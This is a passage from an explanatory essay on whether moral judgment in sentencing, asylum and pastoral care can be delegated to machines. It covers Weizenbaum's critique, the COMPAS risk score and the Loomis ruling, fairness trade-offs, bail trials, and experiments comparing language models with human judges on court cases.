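# Automated decisions in justice, migration and pastoral care, and whether moral judgment can be delegated to machines

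## Three kinds of judgment and what it means to delegate them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions that a person would otherwise make unaided. Banks and insurers have relied on it for decades. Courts, immigration authorities and churches now use it too, and much of their work involves moral judgment, which is judging what someone deserves, is owed or ought to do, rather than finding facts or making predictions. A judge makes a moral judgment when setting a prison term, as does an immigration official deciding whether to grant someone protection, or a priest advising a parishioner about a family quarrel. Whether people can hand these judgments to a machine and still answer for the outcome is a question for law, philosophy and theology as much as for computer science.

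### What the human decides

A judge sentencing a 22-year-old man who has pleaded guilty to burgling a house must establish facts, such as what he took, whether anyone was at home, and how many previous convictions he has. The judge must also apply rules, since the legislature sets a maximum sentence and in many countries guidelines add a range and a discount for a guilty plea. Whether the man will burgle again is a prediction. How much punishment he deserves, and how much of his liberty the state may take to protect people he has not yet harmed, are moral questions. In England and Wales, the Sentencing Act 2020 lists both punishment and public protection among the purposes of sentencing without ranking them, and they often conflict. The man's youth and chaotic childhood make him less to blame but more likely to reoffend, so they are reasons for both a shorter sentence and a longer one. An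 accurate forecast of whether he will reoffend does not settle which consideration should take priority.

After a woman from Ethiopia has her asylum interview, an official must decide whether she is a refugee under the 1951 Refugee Convention. The Convention defines a refugee as a person outside her country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of her race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The list of grounds is a rule. What happened to her is a matter of fact, but witnesses and documents are usually missing, so the official mostly has to decide whether to believe her, a task lawyers call assessing credibility. "Well-founded" calls for a prediction about what would happen if she went back. The official must also make moral judgments about how bad treatment has to be before it amounts to persecution, whether it is reasonable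 to expect her to live quietly in another region, and how much doubt to resolve in her favour, given that a wrong refusal sends a refugee back to her persecutors and a wrong approval admits someone who does not qualify.

The third person is a man whose father is dying. They have not spoken for ten years, and the man asks his priest whether he has to visit. His question involves facts, a prediction (the visit may bring peace or another quarrel) and a religious rule about honouring parents, but nobody issues a ruling, and part of the help is that the priest sits with him. In *Artificial pastoral care*, Stoddart (2023) counts empathic presence among the central features of such care, along with wisdom as opposed to mere information, and the carer's own mortality.

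If the man then makes a Catholic confession, the priest also exercises an office. Under the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, only a priest can administer the sacrament, and he must remember that he is "equally a judge and a physician". He sets a penance that fits the sins and the penitent's condition. He has less discretion (room under a rule to weigh the particular case) than a judge in one respect, because he may not refuse or delay absolution if he has no doubt about the penitent's disposition. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* says he is not the master of God's forgiveness "but its servant". Better information would not give anyone the power to absolve, because that power is not a fact or a prediction.

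### How far the machine goes

Software can enter any of these decisions at four depths. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the software does | Sentencing | Asylum | Pastoral care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds or condenses information | Lists past sentences for similar burglaries | Shortens the interview transcript | Finds passages on forgiveness |
| Scores | Estimates the chance of reoffending | Rates how well the account fits reports on the country | Estimates the risk of suicide from messages |
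| Recommends | Proposes 18 months | Proposes refusal | Suggests that the son visit |
| Decides | Fixes the term | Issues the refusal | Directs the son with no minister involved |

Everything above the bottom row is decision support, because a human formally decides. In practice the rows overlap. If officials accept every recommendation, the recommendation is in effect the decision. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias.

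A summary, in the top row, can influence a decision even though it proposes nothing. Suppose the Ethiopian woman said that soldiers came to her house in Megabit, a month that runs from about 10 March to 8 April. The interpreter rendered it as "March" early in the interview and as "April" an hour later. The interviewer asked about the difference and she explained it. A program then cuts the transcript to one page, where the official reads that the applicant gave two dates for the raid, March and April. This is true, and it contains no score or advice, but it leaves out her explanation, so the official may well disbelieve her. Deciding what to keep was therefore part of judging her case. A tired colleague could have written the same line, but the official could have asked the colleague what she had left out and why.

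### Task, authority and responsibility

Courts depended on delegation long before they had computers. A judge who asks her clerk to read the case law on young burglars and draft the reasons for the sentence has delegated a task. Even if the clerk does most of the work, the draft has no force until the judge adopts it.

Delegating authority goes further, because the delegate's decision binds people even though the judge did not make it. District judges in the United States refer many pretrial disputes to magistrate judges, whose orders stand unless the district judge finds a clear error or a mistake of law.

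Responsibility is harder to delegate. If the clerk overlooked an appeal ruling and the burglar serves six months too long, the judge cannot escape responsibility by telling him that her clerk wrote the draft. She can reprimand the clerk, who also did wrong, but both of them are responsible. A magistrate judge answers for her own orders, but the district judge still answers for what he referred to her and how he reviewed it. If a program replaces the clerk, the reading and drafting may go on much as before, but there is no second person to reprimand. If the judge could not reasonably have caught the error either, the result may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm to which a machine contributed and for which no human can fairly be blamed.

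Catholic confession separates task from authority to an unusual degree. Under canon law, anyone may confess through an interpreter, who relays everything the priest and penitent say and must keep it secret, but cannot absolve. To absolve, a priest needs not only ordination but also a "faculty", which he holds by law or receives from a competent superior, usually the local bishop. The bishop may grant it only to a priest whose suitability is evident or has been shown in an examination, must put a standing grant in writing, and can revoke it for a grave cause. Few offices that install decision software have been as explicit about what they are delegating and who can revoke it.

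To explain when a machine may be given more than a task, Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, distinguishes original decisions, which set a rule, from derivative ones, which apply it. Her example is a hospital nurse who follows the guidelines and places a young woman with chest pain low in the queue. The woman has a heart attack while waiting. Alrawashdeh argues that if the guidelines were flawed, whoever wrote them is to blame. Computers may therefore make derivative decisions, so long as each can be traced to a person willing to take responsibility for it.

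This works for the nurse because the guidelines dictated the patient's place. The argument is weaker for judges, whom Alrawashdeh puts in the same class because they apply laws that others made. The law supplied a range of sentences and several conflicting purposes, and someone other than the legislator had to choose 18 months for this burglar rather than 12. Alrawashdeh grants that many decisions mix the two kinds, and sentencing seems to be one of them. If so, a machine that set the term within the range would be making the sort of decision she wants to keep from machines. Stoddart reaches a comparable position for churches. He leaves room for AI-assisted care, rules out artificial care, and warns against using AI substitutes to abdicate the responsibility to care.

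### Weizenbaum's argument

The claim that people should keep some of this work from computers, no matter what computers can do, owes most to Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot. The program had no knowledge of the world. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper explains that it searched the user's sentence for keywords, broke the sentence up by a rule attached to the keyword, and assembled the pieces into a reply. For example, it turned "I am" and whatever followed into "How long have you been" and the same words. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) notes that Weizenbaum ranked the keyword "everybody" above "I" because people who talk about everybody usually have somebody in mind, and the program could then reply with a question about who that was.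 If nothing matched, it typed something like "please go on".

Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets the client lead, because such a therapist can hold a conversation while appearing to know almost nothing. People's reactions disturbed him. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private, and the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, until then a friend, saw in it the beginnings of automated therapy. Weizenbaum had already noted the danger in his 1966 paper. In a passage reproduced in *How ELIZA’s Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility*, he wrote that the program showed how easily a machine creates an illusion of understanding, and so perhaps "of judgment deserving of credibility".

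Weizenbaum had a different worry about government. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) describes military systems that teams of programmers had patched together over years and then left, so that nobody any longer knew the rules by which the systems worked. Officials still believed that they made the policy, but Weizenbaum wrote that "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says.'" When his father used to end arguments with "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine an author and disagree with him. He also observed that "Whoever dictates the questions in large part determines the answers", which fits the one-page summary of the Ethiopian woman's interview well.

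Weizenbaum made the full argument in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes its central passage, in which Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may even get some of them right. He argues that they should still not be given such tasks, because they would reach their answers "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". A few lines later he gives a different reason, that nobody at present knows how to make computers wise, so nobody should at present give them work that demands wisdom. Building a wise machine would remove only this second reason. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, confirmed that he saw no upper limit to a computer's intelligence. He held that a computer learns about the world differently from a human being, and that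 its intelligence must stay alien to a certain range of human affairs however great it becomes. Progress in AI since 1976 does not refute this, but it makes the argument depend more on what "alien" means, which he would need to explain.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought Weizenbaum's position moralistic. Using programs as psychotherapists, he wrote, "would be moral if it would cure people". Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it did to the patient and to the surgeon. He feared that a patient who confides in a machine learns to see himself as an object. He argued that no one could say what it meant for a treatment to work without first asking what it did to the patient's idea of himself, though neither man had evidence about actual patients.

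Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, was probably the fairest contemporary critic. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) restated the book's argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever language cannot describe. The conclusion is that it is wrong to set computers to tasks that require such understanding. Buchanan objected to the first premise on the grounds that people sometimes want anonymity, as in voting. He added that, pushed to extremes, the view would rank the worst human decision-maker above the best program. The voting example is weak, since nobody who counts a ballot is judging the voter. The other objection is strong, as anyone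 who has read a careless asylum refusal will recognise. Buchanan preferred to ask how a program could give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output. He expected a competent manager to understand the basis of the program's decisions and be willing to override them.

Lawyers soon took up the question too. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges*, D'Amato (1977) asked readers to assume that someone had found an algorithm that settled even the hardest cases by existing law, and that a computer applying it would leave no judicial discretion. He then asked what would be lost or gained. Anyone who thinks something would be lost cannot be objecting to errors of law. They may have in mind a right to a human decision, which is a claim to have a person rather than a machine decide certain matters about oneself.

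### Scores and language models

In an interview with Smithsonian magazine, Stanford researcher Herbert Lin likened the gap between ELIZA and a modern chatbot to the gap between the Wright brothers' plane and a 747. Modern chatbots run on language models, which work quite differently from the statistical scores that courts have used for longer.

To build a risk score, statisticians collect records of people whom the authorities released in the past, note a fixed list of features such as age and earlier convictions, and calculate how strongly each feature was associated with a new arrest. The burglar's score might mean that about forty of a hundred people with similar records were arrested again within two years. The same features always give the same score, and researchers can check scores against what later happened. A language model has no fixed list of features. Its developers train it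 on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to give answers that people rate as useful. It can take in the whole case file and produce a summary, a recommended term or four pages of reasons. The same file can yield different answers on different occasions or after a slight change of wording, and the reasons the model gives may not be what produced the answer. Its recommended term is also harder to check than a risk score, because no later event will show whether the burglar deserved 18 months.

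## Risk scores in sentencing and the Loomis ruling

The best-known risk score in criminal justice is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The American company Northpointe (now Equivant) first developed it in 1998. Prison and probation staff used it to decide how closely to supervise people and what treatment to offer them. Judges later began to see the scores at sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 US states that used some risk score at sentencing, and at least seven more where some counties did.

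### How COMPAS turns answers into a band

A COMPAS assessment draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains how the software gets from there to a score for violent reoffending. It takes five items, multiplies each by a weight (w) and adds up the results:

violence score = − (w₁ × current age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × problems with work and education) + (w₅ × history of non-compliance)

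Each weight reflects how strongly the item went with later violent offences in Northpointe's data. The company treats the weights as a trade secret.

The resulting number means little by itself, so the software compares it with the numbers of a "norm group" of other offenders, ranked and divided into ten equal parts. A person in the lowest tenth gets a 1 and a person in the highest tenth gets a 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. "High risk" therefore means that someone ranks in the top 30% of the norm group, and is not a statement of probability. According to the guide, if the norm group consists of very violent people, even a low score may not mean a low risk.

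Researchers have to follow people over time to learn what the risk bands mean in practice. In a 2012 study of people on probation, New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) found new arrests for 16.9% of the low band, 32.7% of the medium band and 53.8% of the high band. Arrest rates rose with each band, but nearly half of the people in the high band had no new arrest. If one person with a new arrest and one without were picked at random from the New York data, the first would have the higher score about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

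Age has a large effect on the violence score. The guide describes a man of 51 with five arrests for assault, domestic violence and similar offences, which put him in the top tenth for history of violence. His violence score is only 3, because he is middle-aged, was 33 at his first arrest and has always complied with supervision. If he were 25 and had been 16 at his first arrest, the same record would give him an 8. Northpointe leaves the crime he is being sentenced for out of the calculation, because it found that the current crime did not help to predict violence in general.

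### What happened to Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences and alleged that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three on the understanding that the judge could still take them into account.

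Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS chart attached. The chart rated Loomis high risk on all three of its measures: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report also contained a warning against using the scores to choose between prison and probation or to set the severity of a sentence. The judge told Loomis that he had been identified through COMPAS as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

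Loomis argued that the court's use of the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) sets out his three objections. He argued that he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information, because Northpointe kept its method secret. He also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, while COMPAS describes groups. Finally, he objected that the score took his sex into account.

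The court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it pointed out that the report listed 21 questions with Loomis's answers, such as how often police had arrested him (12 times), and that he could have corrected any mistake. This is a weak answer, because a defendant who knows that the software counted 12 arrests still does not know how much weight it gave them, or whether that weight was reasonable. Loomis's expert witness had testified that the judge did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. On group data, the court agreed that a score which determined the sentence would raise a due-process problem, but held that a score used as one factor among several gave the judge fuller information about the individual. On gender, it reasoned that because men reoffend more often, a score that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women.

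The court therefore upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits. They may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may it be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every background report with a COMPAS score must now state these limits, and should warn the judge that:

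- Northpointe has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores class too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the comparison group is national, and nobody has yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- the tool was meant for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

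### Considering a score without relying on it

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that her colleagues had used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. In her view, a judge may consider COMPAS, meaning look at it and weigh it, but would violate due process by relying on it. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) defended the same distinction, describing a court that considers a score but does not base the sentence on it. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

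It is hard to tell whether a judge has kept to this distinction. The trial judge said at a later hearing that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same", and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that he had given it little or no weight. But there is no point in showing judges a score that never changes a sentence, and if it does change one, it made the difference in that case. A defender of the ruling can answer that a letter from the victim may also tip a decision without dominating it, and that the court only meant to stop judges from letting the score alone decide the sentence. That rule is coherent, but the main evidence of compliance is the judge's own account of what he would have done without the score. Even an honest judge might not know that, and this judge gave his account while defending a sentence he had already passed.

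The permitted uses also overlap with the forbidden ones. The court said that a score may help to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is a decision about whether they go to prison. A score can also help to send someone there, because the court allowed judges to consider it when they ask whether an offender can live safely in the community. If the answer is no, an offender in Loomis's position goes to prison, so the two sets of uses cannot be reconciled by saying that scores may only keep people out.

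Justice Shirley Abrahamson added that the court had not understood the tool. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet a majority had refused a brief from Northpointe. She wanted trial judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any score they considered. Buchanan had expected much the same of a manager who used a program's advice, but the manager he described understood the basis of the advice. A judge given three bars on a chart and a list of warnings knows there are reasons for caution but not whether they apply to the defendant.

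### Prediction is not desert

The court accepted that a risk score is a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. Sentencing usually has four aims: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from others. COMPAS was not built to address all of them. Retribution depends on what the defendant deserves for what he did and how far he was to blame, while a risk score is based on what other people with similar records went on to do.

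The formula for violence leaves out the crime before the court but counts problems with work and schooling. Suppose two men plan and carry out a burglary together and share the proceeds equally. If one of them has since lost his job, his score may be higher, though he is no more to blame than his partner. Better prediction would not solve this problem, because even a judge who knew for certain that a man would burgle another house next year would not know how much punishment he deserved for the last one.

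The usual reply is that judges must by law consider more than what an offender deserves. In Wisconsin they must weigh the gravity of the offence, the offender's character and the need to protect the public, and protecting the public requires a prediction. A judge without a risk score will still make one, based on the defendant's manner or the last case that went wrong. The Wisconsin court was worried, with reason, about this kind of intuition.

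The reply shows that prediction has a place in sentencing, but not how much weight it should have. The court quoted the risk assessment researchers John Monahan and Jennifer Skeem, who say courts should not use risk to give offenders "more time than they morally deserve". On this view, what an offender deserves sets the maximum sentence, and the judge may consult a forecast when choosing a term below it. Someone still has to decide what the offender deserves, which records of past reoffending cannot show. The two burglars might also get different terms under the same maximum, and the one with the longer term could fairly ask why he should serve extra months because of what strangers with his employment history had done.

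Youth made the 22-year-old burglar in the previous section both less to blame and more likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, point out that a judge can in theory balance the two, but that many scores weight age heavily without making this clear. A judge who sees only "high risk" may add months to his sentence without realising that much of the risk comes from his age, which she would otherwise have treated as a reason for mercy. Reporting how many points came from age would let her weigh his reduced blame against his higher risk herself.

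### Moral choices in the design

People who build a risk score must decide what counts as reoffending, where "high risk" begins and which mistakes matter most. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that decisions about cut-offs and tolerable errors are value judgments, even when the result looks neutral to its users. In Virginia, for example, the legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so officials set the cut-off to select the 25% with the lowest scores. A different target would have changed how some of these offenders were labelled.

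The dispute over COMPAS and race was about a choice of this kind. In May 2016 ProPublica (2016), a nonprofit news organisation, reported that the formula wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014, and checked who was charged with new crimes within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, their account of the method, adds that white defendants were more often wrongly marked as low risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. Both could be right, as an invented example shows.

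In a hypothetical example, 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, as will 30 of the 100 people in group B. The designers make the labels mean the same in both groups, so that 60% of people labelled high-risk reoffend and 20% of people labelled low-risk do. These figures require 75 high-risk labels in group A, because 60% of 75 is 45 and 20% of the other 25 is 5, which makes 50. They require 25 in group B, because 60% of 25 is 15 and 20% of the other 75 is 15, which makes 30.

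| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| High-risk labels | 75 | 25 |
| High-risk labels given to people who do not reoffend | 30 | 10 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Share of reoffenders wrongly labelled low risk | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A person who will never offend again is about four times as likely to get a high-risk label in group A as in group B. The labels would be fair by Northpointe's test and unfair by ProPublica's.

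The designers could equalise the error rates instead. Suppose that in both groups the tool gives a high-risk label to 70% of the people who will reoffend and 30% of those who will not. Group A then has 35 correct high-risk labels and 15 wrong ones, and group B has 21 of each. A high-risk label therefore means a 70% chance of reoffending in group A but a 50% chance in group B. A judge who treats the label alike in both groups will be too severe on group B or too lenient on group A.

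No cleverer design escapes this. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed that the rates are tied together by arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, and v is the share of its high-risk labels that prove correct, then:

share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × share of reoffenders labelled high risk

This gives 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 60%, for group A and 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.5, or 14%, for group B. When v is the same in both groups and p differs, the two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels. Their three conditions were that a score means the same probability of reoffending in each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and that non-reoffenders do too. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at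 the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

The mathematics does not determine which measure should take priority. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone who comes before her, which favours Northpointe's measure. A defendant who would not reoffend cares about his chance of being wrongly labelled high risk, which favours ProPublica's. How much that mistake matters depends on how the label is used. A wrong label wastes some money if it leads to help with housing, but someone loses years of freedom if it leads to prison. Neither measure corrects the underlying records. Researchers count arrests, charges or convictions, so if police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will appear to reoffend more often even where their conduct is the same.

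### What Virginia's judges did

Most of these arguments assume that the score changes what judges do. Stevenson and Doleac tested this assumption in Virginia. The state had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime in 1994, and it wanted to free prison beds by diverting nonviolent offenders. Its sentencing commission built a score from 1,500 past cases and introduced it statewide in July 2002 for certain people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. If an offender scored below the cut-off, a box on the front of the judge's worksheet marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" was ticked, but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

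Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who scored just below the cut-off with those who scored just above it. The two groups are nearly alike, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cut-off must come from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. This bears on the distinction in *Loomis*, because the recommendation determined whether roughly six in every hundred people near the cut-off were locked up, even though it was not formally binding. Virginia built the recommendation into its sentencing guidelines, however, so a COMPAS chart on its own may well have less influence.

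To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared how outcomes changed after 2002 for offenders eligible for the score and for those who were not. Imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not fall. Judges shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones, and fewer than half of those recommended for diversion got it. This shift should have reduced crime if it put the more dangerous people behind bars, but they found no robust fall in reoffending. Over time judges seemed to use the score less.

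Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants. Age weighed heavily in the score, and after its introduction young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%. Simulations in which an algorithm replaces the judge at bail hearings had predicted large cuts in crime, but Stevenson and Doleac suspect that such studies overestimate how often judges mispredict. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old with a high score may know that he is likely to reoffend but consider him less to blame because of his age.

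This seems the most natural reading, given how long courts have treated youth as a reason for leniency, though a judge's reasons cannot be determined from sentencing data. But in simulations in the version that Stevenson and Doleac published in 2024, strict adherence to the score would have reduced imprisonment overall while lengthening sentences for the young. Judges were also more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring defendant if he was white. Racial gaps did not change detectably across the state, but they widened in the courts that responded most to the score. Susienka writes that COMPAS led to longer sentences for black defendants, but offers no sentencing data. The Virginia results, for a different tool, suggest that the effect depends a good deal on the judge.

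Virginia designed a separate risk score for sex offenders to permit longer sentences for those at high risk. People just above a cut-off did get sentences 34% longer than people just below it, yet sentences for rape fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesize that the score gave judges political cover for leniency, since a judge could point to an offender's low score if he committed another crime. If so, judges were using the score to share the blame for their decisions as well as to inform them.

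Prosecutors and defence lawyers also shape the sentencing decisions that both studies attribute to judges. Most felony cases in Virginia end in a guilty plea, and prosecutors, who can see the risk score while they negotiate, often agree on a sentence with the defence before a judge approves it.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

Risk scores should suit bail hearings better than sentencing. The court has not convicted the defendant, so what they deserve should not matter, and the judge mainly has to predict whether they will return for trial and avoid committing crimes before then. Researchers tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and eight facts about criminal history. A local formula turns the score into a recommendation for either release on a signature or cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free.

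According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff numbered cases as they came in and gave the judge the PSA printout only for even-numbered cases, which made the selection effectively random. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) places the 30-month trial between 2017 and 2019.

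*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 cases. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge released on signature | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended release, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
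| Cash bail in all | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions were slightly closer to the recommendations when she had the printout, but her overall use of cash bail hardly changed. It is harder to establish whether her decisions improved, because nobody can observe what a defendant who had to post bail would have done if released on a signature. Random assignment partly solves this problem, because both sets of cases should contain the same share of people who would misbehave if released. If fewer people are released and then misbehave when the judge has the printout, she must have set bail for more of the people who would have misbehaved. Researchers can weigh this gain against any rise in cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble.

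Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and her error rate was about the same with it as without it. They also estimated that the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge for missed court dates and new violent crime, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. A language model also did worse than the judge. The judge had information that the PSA lacked, which may account for some of her advantage. A trial of this size in one county could miss a small benefit, and the result may depend on the particular judge. The 2025 paper examines how much the judge matters by using the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to a score in different ways and testing how much this changes the measured effect.

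*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial in Utah, covering 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from the papers without a hearing. These judges were harsher than the recommendations, whereas in Dane County the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge. The Utah judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they did not have the PSA, and 23.6% when they did. Even with the PSA, they set cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 46.1% of all cases. The PSA calculates its scores in the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction decides which recommendation follows from which scores, so local officials make a moral choice before any judge sees a case.

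Imai and colleagues also object to risk scores for reasons unrelated to what defendants deserve. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if the court does not intervene, but a judge who wants to protect the public needs to know what intervening would change. The researchers distinguish people who would not offend either way, people whom cash bail would stop from offending, people who would offend either way, and people whom cash bail would push into crime, perhaps because they lost a job while in jail. Someone whom bail would stop and someone who would offend either way may have the same high score, but bail protects the public only from the first.

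Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score", a method not yet made into a working tool, that would take both possible futures into account. To use it, someone must assign numbers to the outcomes, including the cost of bail and the regret of imposing it on a person who would have done nothing wrong. Imai and colleagues show that conclusions about the PSA change with those numbers, and they leave the choice of numbers to the decision-makers.

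## Language models given the same cases as human judges

A language model can read both sides' arguments, pick a winner and write the reasons, whereas a risk score leaves the decision to the judge. Researchers can therefore give a model a case that human judges have already decided and compare the rulings. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, have done this twice to test whether a model would judge as a formalist or a realist. A formalist decides a case by the legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy or consequences. Legal realists hold that judges in practice depart from the rules for moral, ideological and policy reasons, and many think judges are sometimes right to do so.

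### A war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2026) took the first case in *Judge AI* from Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who had given it to 31 US federal judges and later to 91 law students. In the case, a senior officer in the Yugoslav wars supplied an army that attacked civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting the army's crimes. He appealed to the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, arguing that he had never specifically directed his help towards the crimes. The appeal depends on whether the law requires such direction.

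Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants read an earlier ruling that the law does not require specific direction, which supports the conviction. Others read a ruling that it does, which supports reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. A formalist should give weight to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

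Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began, each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgment alone was about 164,000 words, too long for the model to process, so they first had it summarise the judgment and the precedent. The percentages below are calculated from the counts and differences they report.

| Share who upheld the conviction | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
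|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat, precedent supports conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Vuković, precedent supports conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Horvat, precedent supports reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković, precedent supports reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Law professors had expected the precedent to influence the judges more than the defendant's character would. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, found that the precedent had no detectable effect, while the judges were much more lenient toward Horvat than toward the other defendant. Most of that difference is in the top row of the table. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so a few different votes could have changed these results. The students followed the precedent and treated the two defendants alike.

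GPT-4o treated them much alike too. Posner and Saran call it a formalist, but it upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent required it to reverse. They suspect that it had learned from its training text that most appeals fail. The label suits Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro better. Averaged over the four rows, a model that always followed the precedent would differ from the judges by about 58 percentage points and from the students by about 35. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the judges by 58 to 60 points, depending on its settings, and from the students by 33.

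In 12 of 14 reruns with various models and settings, the rulings were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The two exceptions were the GPT-4.1 runs, one at each setting. Some models that could read the whole file responded to the defendant's character, but not reliably. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient to Horvat, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher to him at one setting and showed no significant difference at another.

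None of the written reasons mentioned sympathy, not even those of the judges it seems to have influenced. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its rulings and never discussed policy, though 63% of the students did. Three of the judges gave reasons that contradicted their own votes, which GPT-4o never did.

### An accident in Kansas

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more ordinary case than a war-crimes appeal, taken from an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. In the case, Beatrice Parker suffers severe injuries in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. The court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full sum, while Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judge has 50 minutes to decide which state's law applies.

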